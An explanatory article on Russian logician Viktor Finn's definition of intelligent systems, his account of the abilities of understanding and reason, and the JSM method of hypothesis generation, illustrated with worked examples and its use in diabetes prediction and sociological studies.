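# Viktor Finn's definition of intelligent systems and the abilities of natural intelligence

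## What Finn called an intelligent system

The Russian logician Viktor Finn defined an intelligent system as a computer system that can reason and that imitates and strengthens essential human intellectual abilities. It exercises some of these abilities automatically and others together with a person. The definition excludes many programs that people ordinarily call artificial intelligence (AI), and it comes with a list of the parts a system must contain.

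Viktor Konstantinovich Finn, born on 15 July 1933, worked on the automation of reasoning and on many-valued logic, which allows truth values besides true and false. Philosophie.ch's *Victor K. Finn* lists a paper on many-valued logics that he published with three co-authors in 1982. He also created the JSM method, which is named after the philosopher John Stuart Mill and generates hypotheses from examples and tests them. Math-Net.Ru's *Finn Viktor Konstantinovich*, an entry in a Russian database of mathematical literature, dates his doctorate in technical sciences to 1990. The entry lists his institutions, including the Russian State University for the Humanities and VINITI, the Russian institute that has gathered and distributed scientific information since 1952. In 2021 he headed the university's department of intelligent systems in the humanities.

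### A field and its main product

In the abstract of a 2018 talk, *Начала точной эпистемологии и искусственный интеллект* ("Elements of exact epistemology and artificial intelligence"), Finn defined AI as a scientific and practical field that uses computer systems to imitate and strengthen human cognition and rational behaviour. In *Усилители умственных способностей человека* ("Amplifiers of human mental abilities"), a 2021 interview with Andrei Morozov, he said that AI is a field of research and applications, not a product, and that even IT specialists often confuse the two. He laughed when the heads of machine-intelligence laboratories told him that they applied AI, because to him this was like saying that a cash register applies mathematics. In his view, they applied separate procedures, some of which had nothing to do with AI.

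If AI is a field of study, it makes little sense to ask whether a device "has AI in it." One can ask instead whether the device is an intelligent system, Finn's term for the field's main product.

In *Анализ рациональности мнений и объективизация опроса* ("Analysis of the rationality of opinions and the objectification of surveys"), Finn and Mikheyenkova (2022) wrote that intelligent systems imitate and strengthen some aspects of intellectual activity, chiefly the cognitive ones. Only some of these can run automatically. Setting goals, for instance, needs a human at the machine.

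### The parts of the system

Finn's 2018 abstract contains a formula for the system and another for its working part:

Intelligent system = (fact base + knowledge base) + solver + convenient interface

Solver = reasoner + calculator + synthesiser

The fact base holds descriptions of examples. In *On the Approach to Intelligent Data Analysis in the Social Sciences*, Maria Mikheyenkova, Finn's long-standing co-author, describes JSM Socio, a system that applies the JSM method to sociological data. A complete record in its fact base has the form ⟨X, S, [φ]⟩ ⇒ Y, where X is a set of personal traits such as social position and biography, S describes the person's situation, [φ] is the set of the person's opinions, and Y is what the person does. Positive facts describe people who show the behaviour under study, and negative facts describe people who do not. A further group contains people whose behaviour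 is not yet known. In a study of civic engagement conducted with the Institute of Sociology of the Russian Academy of Sciences, the positive examples were political activists. The negative examples were members of public organisations who stayed out of politics, people who helped others privately, and citizens who took part in nothing.

The knowledge base holds general knowledge. In JSM Socio, this includes what sociologists already accepted and new knowledge produced by the system's own procedures. Finn specified that both the fact base and the knowledge base can grow, and his idea of discovery depends on this growth. The system forms a hypothesis about a cause, the researcher adds facts, and the system reasons again over the enlarged base. A hypothesis that keeps the same kind of truth value through a series of such enlargements counts as an empirical regularity.

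The reasoner is the part of the solver that forms and tests hypotheses. It combines induction, which infers a cause from what similar examples have in common, with analogy and abduction, and it may also use deduction. In *Plausible reasoning for the problems of cognitive sociology* (2011), Finn and Mikheyenkova explained analogy as the step from a causal relation to a prediction about unknown properties. Abduction is then used to check whether the hypotheses explain the facts adequately.

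Finn named the calculator and the synthesiser in the abstract without describing them. The calculator presumably does the numerical work. A survey method that Finn and Mikheyenkova proposed suggests how reasoning and calculation might be divided. Respondents judge a list of statements, and the researcher writes down in advance how the statements depend on one another logically. The method then uses deduction to test whether each distinct set of answers contradicts those dependencies. Afterwards, it calculates the ratio δ = |K\*| / |K′|, where K′ is the collection of distinct sets of answers that respondents gave and K\* is the part of it that passed the test. If respondents gave 40 different sets of answers and 30 were consistent, δ would be 0.75. The synthesiser's role is less clear. Finn used the phrase "synthesis of cognitive procedures" for the work of the reasoner, so the synthesiser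 must do something else, perhaps combining the results of reasoning and calculation into a solution.

A system that leaves some abilities to a human cannot work without a "convenient interface". JSM Socio, for example, displays its results as a tree of hypotheses. The sociologist reads the tree, interprets the causes the system has found and builds a typology of citizens from them.

Finn called the reasoner the main module. The two bases store material and the calculator processes numbers, while the reasoner draws conclusions that go beyond what the stored facts already contain. A theorem prover could not replace it because, as Mikheyenkova argues, human reasoning does not reduce to proof from axioms, and sociology has few axioms to start from. Finn held this view long before 2018. In *Plausible inferences and plausible reasoning*, Finn (1988) treated formal models of reasoning as the central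 aspect of any "intelligentlike" system. Arskii and Finn (2008) later wrote a 34-page article on the design of such systems, *Принципы конструирования интеллектуальных систем* ("Principles of constructing intelligent systems").

### AI systems, intelligent systems and robots

Finn applied the term "AI system" to any computer system that uses known AI tools, such as decision trees, neural networks, genetic algorithms or inference from precedents. Such a system need not be intelligent, because an intelligent system has to reason. He told Morozov that an AI system may use computation alone to do what a person does. An intelligent robot is an intelligent system with sensors and moving machinery.

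Morozov said he would call a robot intelligent if it could sense its battery running down, get to a socket, charge itself and disconnect. Finn disagreed, because recognising a condition and responding to it are very few of the abilities in question. He considered this a robot with an AI system inside. To count as intelligent, it would have to be able to reason. Finn thought that a robot containing a complete intelligent system would be a great achievement for humanity.

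Finn classed programs that rely on decision trees as AI systems but not as intelligent systems. Yet he allowed an intelligent system to use decision trees when preparing its data, so the tools inside a system do not determine its class. His colleagues do not use the two terms uniformly. Mikheyenkova at one point writes "intelligent systems (AI-systems)" as though they were synonyms.

Finn's criterion can be read loosely or strictly. In the interview he asked only whether the robot could reason, and he added that one may speak of degrees of intelligence where a machine has some of the basic abilities. The 2018 formula requires a reasoner that combines induction, analogy and abduction. A program that only proves theorems reasons in the ordinary sense, so it might pass the looser test, but it lacks most of what Finn put into the reasoner. The stricter reading fits his work better, since he made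 the reasoner central to the system.

### Exact epistemology and the four kinds of intelligence

To build a reasoner, a programmer needs an account of how people reach new knowledge, and it must be precise enough to turn into software. Finn called this account exact epistemology, after the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. In the 2018 abstract he described it as the body of ideas, concepts, logical tools and heuristics (workable but fallible procedures) for discovering new knowledge. In 2022 Finn and Mikheyenkova presented it as a discipline that studies how someone seeking knowledge interacts with the thing studied, generates new knowledge and comes to accept it. They considered it the intellectual foundation of AI.

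Their treatment of opinions shows what "exact" means here. For each statement p in a survey, a respondent has a set of arguments in favour, g⁺(p), and a set of arguments against, g⁻(p). The answer is "yes" (value 1) if the respondent has only arguments in favour, and "no" (value −1) if there are only arguments against. Someone with arguments on both sides gets the value 0, and someone with none gets the value τ. People would ordinarily call both of these last two respondents "undecided", but the four-valued logic distinguishes them in a form a computer can use.

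Finn's many-valued logics also had support outside his own group. Tarasov (2021), of the Bauman Moscow State Technical University, reviewed Finn's 2021 book on intelligence and the information society in *Philosophy of artificial intelligence, system of cognitive sciences...* and gave these logics an important role in the problem of understanding in AI. Tarasov also thought that both engineering and the humanities needed Finn's combination of plausible reasoning methods.

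The key concept of exact epistemology is theoretical intelligence, Finn's idealised model of the intelligence that produces new knowledge. It consists of a system of knowledge, a set of intellectual abilities and the higher mental functions, such as intuition and imagination. Finn linked it to what the psychologist Max Wertheimer called productive thinking. He told Morozov that intelligence in the broad sense also has three other forms.

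Common-sense intelligence is in some respects harder to describe than theoretical intelligence. Finn thought researchers could approach it either by simplifying the model of theoretical intelligence and giving it a simple fact base, or by studying experimentally how different classes of people behave. Surveys involve both kinds of intelligence, since a sociologist using theoretical intelligence questions respondents who answer from common sense. Pathological intelligence matters to psychiatry because researchers could model mental illnesses by learning how and why the ideal intelligence breaks down. Finn thought artistic intelligence was beyond the reach of science because nobody was likely to automate it. Morozov pointed out that auction houses were already selling pictures made by AI and that professional musicians could not tell some machine-made music from human work. Finn answered that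 this was imitation, which brought nobody closer to understanding creativity.

Finn probably began with theoretical intelligence because he defined AI as a means of strengthening cognition, and theoretical intelligence is the form that extends knowledge. He also used it as the standard for two of the other forms, treating common sense as a simplified version of it and pathology as a damaged one. But a model of the ideal researcher may explain little about how most people usually think, and Finn conceded as much in his remark about the difficulty of common sense.

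Finn had another reason for starting from abilities rather than the brain. Morozov mentioned the neuroscientist Konstantin Anokhin, who had said that his group was close to a full model of the brain by 2024. Finn replied that contemporary science has no language for solving the problem of how nervous tissue gives rise to knowledge. In his view, AI should therefore study the phenomenology of intelligence, meaning intelligence as it appears in thinking, regardless of what produces it.

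### The objection from Newton

Morozov doubted Finn's assumption that one must clarify what intelligence is before building machines that have it. He pointed out that Newton's law works even though physicists still argue about the nature of gravity, and gave Carnot's laws of heat engines as another example. AI systems already work too, so he saw no reason for their development to wait for a theory of intelligence.

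The first of Finn's two answers concerned progress. He said that in 2019 specialists from Stanford and IBM had named three areas of growth for AI: partnerships between humans and machines, a general theory of reasoning that would include machine learning, and intelligent robots. He thought all three required an understanding of intelligence. Without academic research into it, people could improve and spread useful technologies, but nothing qualitatively new would come of them. Success on practical problems might then create the illusion of a golden age.

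Finn's other answer was that Newton's and Carnot's theories came with mathematics that engineers could apply, but no universal mathematical apparatus exists for imitating human reasoning. Deduction cannot provide one, because people also guess, compare, draw analogies and explain when they make decisions or do research.

Finn seems not to have noticed how much he concedes with the mathematical answer. Newton had equations for gravity but no account of what it was. If equations were enough for him, then AI needs a mathematics of reasoning rather than an understanding of the nature of intelligence. Finn's own practice supports this reading, since he set aside the question of how the brain produces thought and formalised reasoning anyway. The demand for a universal apparatus is also too strong. Newton's law covers only gravitation, and the JSM method covers only problems in which one can define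 the similarity of examples.

Carnot is also an awkward case for Finn. Carnot published his theory in 1824, more than a century after the first practical steam engines, and based it on the mistaken idea that heat is a fluid. Engineers had already improved the engine greatly by then. Finn could say that this was only improvement, but he gave Morozov no test for telling improvement from real development, so the claim is hard to confirm or refute.

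The reply still has some merit. Newton's law lets an astronomer calculate what will happen in cases nobody has observed, as Edmond Halley did when he predicted the return of a comet for 1758. Finn made a related complaint about the programs that had mastered the board game Go, saying that their builders had processed a vast amount of information without finding a law by which the solutions arise. On this view, Morozov's comparison fails because Newton lacked a mechanism but had a law, while the makers of a successful AI system may not even have a law.

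That is a good reason to want a theory of reasoning, but it doesn't rule out building a reasoning machine without one. If engineers built such a machine by trial and error, it could meet Finn's criterion of being able to reason even if it had no separate module that anyone could identify as the reasoner in his formula.

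## Which human abilities the system should imitate

Finn insisted on reasoning, but he also listed other abilities. In the 2021 interview, he assigned eight abilities to understanding, the side of theoretical intelligence that works with facts and procedures, and a smaller group to reason, which forms principles and concepts. The division matters to anyone who builds or judges a system, because Finn thought a machine could carry out understanding but only support reason.

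### What Finn took from Kant

Finn credited Immanuel Kant with dividing cognition into three aspects: intuition (direct awareness of objects through the senses), understanding and reason. Finn kept understanding and reason as the two sides of theoretical intelligence and left intuition out. He did not explain the omission, though he remarked that researchers were already modelling perception and movement, and that abstract thought was the harder problem.

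Finn borrowed Kant's terms loosely. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant called the understanding the faculty of rules and reason the faculty of principles, and Finn's division agrees with this. But Kant also made the understanding the faculty of concepts and assigned chains of inference to reason, while Finn did roughly the reverse. For readers who know Kant, Finn's lists are therefore a better guide to his meaning than the names are.

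### Three kinds of knowledge

According to Finn, intelligence has two sides. Understanding uses declarative and procedural knowledge, while reason produces conceptual knowledge. Finn (2015) defined these three kinds of knowledge for computer systems in *О неаристотелевском строении понятий* ("On the non-Aristotelian structure of concepts").

Declarative knowledge consists of statements about the subject. "This patient has a fever" is a fact, and "all patients with this infection have a fever" is general knowledge. Procedural knowledge consists of the algorithms in the solver and the strategies that combine kinds of inference with calculation. Conceptual knowledge consists of the definitions and principles behind the system, and Finn wrote that it guides the people who create the system.

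The JSM method uses all three kinds of knowledge. Its descriptions of examples are declarative, and its rules of inference are procedural. One of its principles is that when facts are similar, the effect under study will be consistently present or consistently absent. Someone had to accept this principle before writing the rules, which the program applies on every run.

### The eight abilities of understanding

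Finn gave no examples when he listed the eight abilities to Morozov. A small data set that he used for another purpose in the 2015 paper can provide examples of most of the abilities. In it, capital letters stand for an object's components and small letters for its properties. These could be, for example, the parts of a molecule and its effects on the body.

| Object | What the fact base holds |
|---|---|
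| ABPQ | has p and q |
| ABMN | has p, q and l |
| CNSP | lacks m and g |
| CNDG | lacks m and g |
| ABL | unknown whether it has p and q |
| CNMK | unknown whether it has m and g |

*Finding what is essential in data* means separating what matters for the question from what is incidental. The two objects with p and q share only A and B, so a system with this ability picks out AB and ignores P, Q, M and N.

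When someone asks whether ABL has p and q, the system should *choose premises relevant to the goal* and leave aside the facts about CNSP and CNDG, which concern m and g. A program that went through everything in its memory might give the right answer here without having this ability.

*Reasoning*, in the sense that interested Finn most, means drawing conclusions that go beyond the stored facts. A system reasons when it infers from the first two objects that AB causes p and q, but not when it merely looks up and reports that ABPQ has p.

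*Combining cognitive procedures* means using the results of one kind of inference in another. Induction yields the hypothesis that AB causes p and q. Analogy then applies this hypothesis to ABL to predict that it has both properties, and a parallel step predicts that CNMK lacks m and g. Finn's system adds these predictions to its examples and repeats induction and analogy until no new hypotheses appear. A program with separate modules for induction and analogy would not combine them if neither module used the other's results.

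To *explain*, the system returns to the facts it started with. Finn's condition is that for every initial positive fact there should be a hypothesis under which something inside the object causes the effect. AB explains p and q in both objects, but nothing explains why ABMN also has l. Finn allowed a system to accept hypotheses when the facts only partly satisfy this condition, so the gap does not rule out the hypothesis, though a system that explains well should still show the gap.

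*Arguing for decisions* requires reasons for and against a conclusion. In the example there is a pattern in favour of AB as the cause and none against it. If the researcher adds two objects, ABR and ABT, that both lack p and q, there is also a pattern against it, and under Finn's basic rules the system must change its assessment from "true" to "contradictory". A program that printed a prediction without the reasons for it would not show this ability, however accurate it was.

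*Cognitive curiosity* fits the list less easily than the other abilities. A system with a modest form of it would detect the unexplained l and request more objects that have it. A more ambitious system that chose its own questions would be setting goals, which Finn's group left to the human. Finn also counted initiative among the functions nobody can formalise. Curiosity as an ability of understanding therefore probably means looking for gaps within a task that a person has set.

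*Learning* means that new examples change what the system concludes. The system in the example would learn from ABR and ABT if it withdrew its hypothesis about AB. In the 2015 paper, Finn attributed this ability to the growth of the system's stores and wrote that learning could be automatic or interactive.

### Principles, generalisations and concepts

Finn described reason more briefly. It formulates principles and theories, makes generalisations and turns unclear ideas into concepts.

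The example above assumes that similarity between objects is a guide to causes, a principle that none of its steps could have produced. The principle does not hold everywhere. Finn distinguished a world of random events, a world in which definite influences produce or prevent the effect, and a world that mixes the two. He required researchers to decide which world the data belong to before induction begins. To have this ability, a system would have to propose such a principle and determine where it applies.

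Generalisation is harder to classify. Finn called the step by analogy in the JSM method an "inductive generalisation", and the machine performs it by itself. If generalising belongs to reason, he must have meant something wider, perhaps the move from many hypotheses to a theory that covers them. Someone who used the list but missed this distinction could credit a system with reason merely because it generalises from examples.

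Finn was most precise about turning ideas into concepts. Textbooks of traditional logic describe a concept by its content (a set of essential features) and its scope (the set of objects that have those features). Finn thought this too simple for science. For the concepts his system uses, he started from the logician Gottlob Frege's triangle, which links a name, a meaning and the things the name applies to, and added a procedure that uses the meaning to find those things in the data. For these concepts, an idea has become clear once there is a language to state it in, a definition, and a procedure that picks out the cases.

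One of Finn's own examples is the empirical regularity, which begins as the unclear idea of a pattern that persists as the data grow. To turn this idea into a concept, Finn supplemented the test for a stable truth value with a measure of how much the hypotheses from different enlargements of the fact base contradict one another. On this measure, 0 marks an empirical law, and a value of up to 0.2 marks an empirical tendency. Once a person has written down this definition, a computer can search for regularities.

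Another example is the algorithm. People followed recipes for calculation long before Alan Turing, Emil Post and Andrei Markov defined exactly what such a recipe is. In these cases people refined the ideas. By the same standard, a system would have this ability only if it supplied the definition and the procedure itself. Finn told Morozov that nobody can model how a concept forms from an unclear idea without the interactive mode.

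### How the versions differ

The 2018 abstract has a shorter list: recognising the essential in data, goal-setting, reasoning, reflection, argumentation and learning. Three years later Finn added choosing premises, explanation, curiosity and combining procedures, the last of which he had assigned to the reasoner in 2018. He left out goal-setting and moved reflection to the functions that nobody can formalise. Neither list is complete, since the 2018 one ends with "etc." and Finn introduced the eight in the interview as "some of" the abilities.

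In 2020, Mikheyenkova classed reasoning, argumentation, learning and explanation as abilities for the automatic mode. She assigned to the interactive mode setting goals, forming and adapting theories, and choosing a strategy of reasoning. A strategy is a particular set of inductive rules, such as one that rejects any hypothesis with a counterexample.

The table combines these versions. "Inferred" marks a mode that follows only from Finn's general statement that the machine carries out understanding and supports reason.

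| Ability | Side of intelligence | Mode | Source and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding what is essential in data | Understanding | Automatic (inferred) | Finn 2018, Finn 2021 |
| Choosing relevant premises | Understanding | Automatic (inferred) | Finn 2021 |
| Reasoning | Understanding | Automatic | Finn 2018, Mikheyenkova 2020, Finn 2021 |
| Combining cognitive procedures | Understanding | Automatic (inferred), but a human helps choose the strategy | Mikheyenkova 2020, Finn 2021 |
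| Explaining | Understanding | Automatic | Mikheyenkova 2020, Finn 2021 |
| Arguing for decisions | Understanding | Automatic | Finn 2018, Mikheyenkova 2020, Finn 2021 |
| Cognitive curiosity | Understanding | Automatic (inferred) | Finn 2021 |
| Learning | Understanding | Automatic or interactive | Finn 2015, Finn 2018, Mikheyenkova 2020, Finn 2021 |
| Formulating principles and theories | Reason | Interactive | Mikheyenkova 2020 (theories), Finn 2021 |
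| Generalising | Reason | Interactive (inferred) | Finn 2021 |
| Turning unclear ideas into concepts | Reason | Interactive | Finn 2021 |
| Goal-setting | Not assigned | Interactive | Finn 2018, Mikheyenkova 2020 |
| Reflection | Higher mental function | Unclear | Finn 2018, Finn 2021 |

Finn's two lists seem to conflict over goal-setting and reflection. The 2018 abstract allowed for both automatic and interactive modes but did not specify which mode each ability needs. The interactive mode resolves the conflict over goal-setting, because the human supplies the goal and the system works towards it.

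Reflection, or thinking about one's own thinking, is a harder case. A program can strengthen it without formalising it. For example, a sociologist who studies a tree of hypotheses may notice that she had sorted her respondents by an assumption she never examined. But she does all the reflecting, and it is hard to see how the program imitates her. The conflict remains unless it is enough for the system to strengthen an ability without imitating it.

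Finn may have used "imitate" loosely, as Mikheyenkova did when she wrote that a system can imitate the correction of knowledge in interactive mode, where a human helps correct it. She also called the mental process "poorly formalized", which is weaker than Finn's claim that its functions cannot be formalised. It is safer to follow the 2021 version and ask whether the system gives its user something to reflect on.

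### Using the list as a checklist

Finn allowed for degrees of intelligence but gave Morozov no scale or threshold. Counting the abilities would not provide one, because they overlap and the same capacity would be counted several times. A system cannot combine kinds of inference unless it can reason, and in the JSM method explanation is part of reasoning.

Finn's own assessment of neural networks does not fully match the list either. He said in the interview that they realise only two intellectual abilities, recognition and learning. Learning is one of the eight abilities on the list, but recognition is included only if it means finding what is essential in data. A network that labels photographs correctly may not be doing this, since it may have relied on an incidental feature such as the background. So neural networks, as Finn describes them, have one or two of the eight abilities, depending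 on how one reads "recognition".

Finn's list works better as a profile of a system's abilities. Reasoning, which Finn required of every intelligent system, can be the minimum requirement. The user can then record each of the other abilities separately, with the evidence for it and any human help the system needed.

The eight abilities describe a researcher's mind. They do not include following a conversation, finding one's way through a crowded room or guessing what another person wants. Finn chose theoretical intelligence because he considered it the most productive kind, and he doubted that anyone could model the generation of new ideas without understanding the abilities behind theoretical intelligence. Another possible reason appears in the 2015 paper, where Finn observed that common-sense knowledge, like much of the knowledge in the human sciences, often relies on poorly defined ideas.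 A system that needs exact descriptions of its facts has little to work with until someone clarifies those ideas.

These are good grounds if the system is meant to help with research. They are weaker for a household robot or a general assistant, because doing well on this list is neither necessary nor sufficient for being useful in those roles.

The list also resembles Finn's own method fairly closely. One run of the JSM procedure on six objects illustrated nearly all the abilities of understanding. He may have designed the method to match abilities he had identified independently, or he may have derived the abilities from the method. If he derived them from the method, a JSM system would have an advantage over any system that reaches new knowledge another way. An evaluator can reduce this risk by testing for the result, such as a sound explanation or a justified change of mind, without requiring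 the system to reach it by induction, analogy and abduction in Finn's order.

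## How the machine and the researcher divide the work

In the JSM method, a researcher describes the examples and chooses the rules of inference, and the machine uses those rules to form and test hypotheses. The researcher then judges the results and decides whether to add facts, change the rules or stop.

### From examples to predictions

Suppose a researcher wants to know why some objects show a certain effect. She describes each object as a set of components and records whether it shows the effect.

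| Case | Components | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c | yes |
| 2 | a, b, d | yes |
| 3 | a, d, e | no |
| 4 | b, c, e | no |
| 5 | a, b, f | unknown |
| 6 | c, d, f | unknown |
| 7 | a, b, e | unknown |

She must also judge whether the method suits her problem. Shesternikova (2016), in *О применении интеллектуальной системы прогнозирования развития диабета у больных хроническим панкреатитом* ("On the use of an intelligent system for predicting diabetes in patients with chronic pancreatitis"), gave four conditions. It must be possible to define the similarity of examples, there must be both positive and negative examples, the data must contain causes of both outcomes, and some regularities must persist as the data grow. Before she starts, the researcher can check the first two conditions but has to assume the other two.

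Next she chooses a strategy. In this example, a cause must be common to at least two cases and absent from every counterexample. *A Meta-Learning Algorithm for Interrogative Agendas* (2023) describes the ban on counterexamples similarly. Some positive examples share the features in a positive hypothesis, and no negative example has them all. Requiring two cases prevents the machine from "explaining" a case by its own full description.

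The machine now begins with induction. It uses a version of Mill's method of agreement, which involves finding what cases with the same outcome have in common. This is one of Mill's five methods, which Finn (2010) set out to formalise in *J.S. Mill’s inductive methods in artificial intelligence systems. Part I*. Cases 1 and 2 share a and b. Case 3 has a without b, and case 4 has b without a, so neither negative case has both. The machine therefore accepts {a, b} as a cause of the effect, although it would have rejected a or b alone. By the same reasoning, it accepts {e}, which cases 3 and 4 share, as a cause of the effect's absence.

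Analogy carries these causes over to the unknown cases. The statement that a case has the effect takes one of the four truth values that Finn also used for survey answers, with causes in place of arguments:

- true (1), if the case contains a cause of the effect and no cause of its absence;
- false (−1), if it contains a cause of the absence and no cause of the effect;
- contradictory (0), if it contains causes of both kinds;
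- undetermined (τ), if it contains neither.

Case 5 contains {a, b} but not e, so the machine predicts that it has the effect. Case 6 contains neither cause, so it stays undetermined. Case 7 contains both, so it is contradictory. None of the three gets the value "false", but a case {d, e, f} would, because it contains e but not {a, b}.

The researcher gets no prediction for cases 6 and 7. She needs more examples to settle case 6, but for case 7 she needs to know which cause prevails when both are present. *A Meta-Learning Algorithm for Interrogative Agendas* notes that some related classification programs use a majority vote in both situations. A vote would give her an answer but hide why the case was difficult.

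Finn's notation also separates what people recorded from what the machine concluded. In Mikheyenkova's account, each truth value comes with a number for how many times the machine has applied the rules of inference. A recorded fact has the number 0, so a user can tell that case 1 is an observation and case 5 is a prediction.

Finally, the machine uses abduction to check its hypotheses against the original cases. {a, b} explains cases 1 and 2, and {e} explains cases 3 and 4. Since the hypotheses explain all the initial facts, the machine accepts them.

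### A case without an explanation

The researcher now adds case 8, which has the components c and g and shows the effect. It shares c with case 1 and nothing with case 2. But c also occurs in case 4, which lacks the effect, so the machine cannot accept c as a cause. The machine keeps the hypothesis {a, b} because case 8 does not contradict it. But the hypothesis does not explain case 8, so the machine can now explain only two of the three positive cases.

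The machine can report this gap, but the researcher has to decide what to do about it. She might first check whether the description of case 8 leaves out a component. If the description is right, she could look for more cases. Suppose she finds case 9, which has g and h and shows the effect. Cases 8 and 9 share g, and no negative case contains it, so {g} becomes a second cause and the machine can explain every positive case again.

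She could also drop the ban on counterexamples for causes of the effect. The machine would then accept {c}, which explains case 8 without new data, and predict the effect in case 6, which contains c. But case 4 would then contain a supposed cause of the effect without showing the effect. Loosening the rules makes the abductive check easier to pass, so a complete explanation of the data is weak evidence when the researcher has loosened them to get it.

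### How a hypothesis becomes a regularity

One run of the method produces hypotheses, which become empirical regularities only if they persist as the fact base grows. Shesternikova used a strict definition of the strongest kind, the empirical law, with four requirements:

1. The hypothesis about the cause has the same truth value in every version of the fact base.
2. A prediction also has the same truth value in every version.
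3. The object of that prediction contains the cause.
4. In every version, the share of cases that the hypotheses explain reaches a threshold that the researcher has chosen.

The constructed example has three versions: cases 1 to 7, cases 1 to 8, and cases 1 to 9. The hypothesis {a, b} is true in all three, and so is the prediction for case 5, which contains a and b. The share of positive cases explained is 1 in the first version, 0.67 in the second, and 1 in the third. {a, b} is therefore an empirical law with a threshold of 0.6 but not with a threshold of 0.8, even though the data and the reasoning are the same. The hypothesis {g} appears only in the last version, so it is too early to tell whether it will persist.

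*The Heuristics of Detection of Empirical Regularities by JSM Reasoning* (Finn and Shesternikova, 2018) connects empirical laws with necessity, the weaker empirical tendencies with possibility, and "suspicious" tendencies with weak possibility.

Persistence is a less severe test than it may sound, because each version of the fact base contains the previous one. Cases 1 and 2 stay in the data, so they will always share a and b. Under the strategy used here, only a new negative case that contains both a and b can remove the hypothesis. Persistence therefore measures whether the hypothesis survives new counterexamples, and it means little if the researcher adds few negative cases or only ones unlike the positive cases. Finn's method partly addresses this by using several strategies and extending the fact base in different ways.

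### Predicting diabetes

The best documented use is medical. Chronic pancreatitis, a lasting inflammation of the pancreas, can lead to pancreatogenic diabetes. Shesternikova, Pankratova and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligent system for chronic pancreatitis patient’s diabetes development prediction*, were the first to apply the JSM method to a sequence of growing fact bases. Shesternikova's 2016 article reports two further experiments with the system.

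The data came from a gastroenterology department in Moscow. The researchers and medical experts turned each patient's history into a list of nearly forty characteristics, many of them divided into ranges. One patient, for example, was listed as aged 41 to 60, underweight and ill for more than 15 years. The ranges affect the reasoning because they determine which patients count as similar. A patient aged 60 is in the same age range as one aged 41, but not one aged 61.

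The positive examples were patients with pancreatogenic diabetes, and the negative examples were patients with no diabetes or with diabetes of another origin. The first fact base had 81 patients (20 positive and 61 negative), the second 123 (33 and 90) and the third 153 (38 and 115). The article gives the last total as 155, but the two groups add up to 153. The system also had to make predictions for ten other patients, and the researchers received the true answers only after it had finished.

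Shesternikova ran 16 strategies, combining four rules for causes of diabetes with four for causes of its absence. Half of these rules banned counterexamples. Her results for the first experiment, regrouped by where the ban applied, were as follows:

| Ban on counterexamples | Rule for causes of absence | Strategies | Correct | Contradictory | Undetermined | Opposite of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
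| For both kinds of cause | Agreement | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| For both kinds of cause | Difference | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Only for causes of diabetes | Either | 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Only for causes of absence | Agreement | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Only for causes of absence | Difference | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| For neither | Either | 4 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Without the ban, the machine accepted so many causes of both kinds that nine of the ten predictions were contradictory. Yet the simplest strategy without the ban, which used agreement alone, explained every patient in all three fact bases. The two best strategies explained only 97% of the positive and 90% of the negative patients in the largest base. So the abductive check could not have identified the best strategy here, and the researchers needed the ten known outcomes to find it.

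Ten patients are too few to establish how accurate the system is. Six of them did not have pancreatogenic diabetes, so someone who ruled it out every time would have been right about six of the ten. The researchers also compared all 16 strategies on the same ten patients, so the best strategy's score may be partly due to luck. A fair test would apply that strategy to new patients.

The researchers gave the experts the list of causes that had qualified as empirical laws and asked them to rate each one from 4 (most credible) to 1 (meaningless). One top-rated cause combined certain ranges of the hormone somatostatin and of C-peptide with a marked shortage of digestive enzymes. Another hypothesis, which attributed the absence of diabetes to an illness of 5 to 10 years with a milder enzyme shortage, got the lowest rating. It had persisted through every enlargement under several strategies, including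 the two that predicted best, and a person still had to point out that it made no medical sense.

The researchers suspected that patients with other forms of diabetes were "noise" among the negative examples. They removed these patients and repeated the experiment, with 138 patients in the largest base. The meaningless hypothesis disappeared, and two causes of diabetes now emerged under all 16 strategies. The explanations improved more than the predictions did. Two strategies each gained one correct answer, but the best score stayed at eight.

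The machine finds combinations that satisfy its rules, but someone with medical knowledge has to separate causes from signs. For example, both of the top-rated causes of the absence of diabetes that Shesternikova printed include blood sugar between 4.5 and 6.5 millimoles per litre. That is a normal level, which is a sign that someone does not have diabetes, and it would be odd to call it the reason.

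Finn's group continued this work in *Application of the JSM Method of Automated Research Support to Predict Diabetes* (Shesternikova, Finn and colleagues, 2023), which applied a generalised version of the method to the same disease. Shesternikova and colleagues also built a system that predicts whether a patient needs computed tomography. Others have used the method outside medicine. *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (2017) mentions its use in dating birch-bark documents from medieval Novgorod.

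### Political and civic activists

Sociologists and Finn's group first experimented with the method in 1997 and 1998, according to *The JSM-method in qualitative sociological research* (2016). In the later study of civic engagement with JSM Socio, the researchers included the city's administrative status, cultural standing and population income when describing each respondent's situation. They recorded opinions as each respondent's assessments of a list of statements.

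To compare political activists with civic activists and the less active groups, the machine searched for the largest sets of characteristics that respondents shared. Sociologists treated each set as the core of a social type. They derived its subtypes from further characteristics that only some people in the type shared.

Mikheyenkova reported that political activists consistently saw themselves as the people who act in society and denied that role to others. Civic activists gave the role to citizens in general and said they were ready to help solve social problems. She described the political activists' attitude as a "leader" ideology passed down from the political authorities, and suggested that recognising civic partners made them uncomfortable because it called their own role into question. The contrast in attitudes came from the data analysis, but the explanation is a sociologist's interpretation,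 since the encoding does not record why respondents hold their opinions.

She also found that the region contributed significantly to differences in civic engagement. A related study of volunteers found that people moved quite often between "systemic" and "non-systemic" activism, so she inferred that the two groups' values did not conflict. *Knowledge Discovery in Social Research* (Mikheyenkova and Klimova, 2018) likewise reported significant differences between political and civic activists.

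Mikheyenkova's account is hard to assess because it lacks the kind of figures that the diabetes study reports. She does not give the number of respondents, the size of each group, the number of hypotheses or the share of respondents that the hypotheses explained. She reports no test of predictions on people whose behaviour was unknown to the system. She writes that statistical methods would have had difficulty detecting the movement between groups of volunteers, but does not describe trying them. The findings are plausible and may be useful to sociologists, but they do not show that JSM Socio works better than a careful reading of the same interviews or a conventional statistical analysis.

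### The partner system

In his interview with Morozov, Finn concluded from this division of work that the main product of AI is a partner human-machine system, which carries out understanding and only supports reason. He credited the term to Tomasz Gergely, who co-wrote the 2010 book *Cognitive Reasoning* with O. M. Anshakov. Finn and Mikheyenkova even assigned the partner system the role of the knower, the subject who carries out the inquiry.

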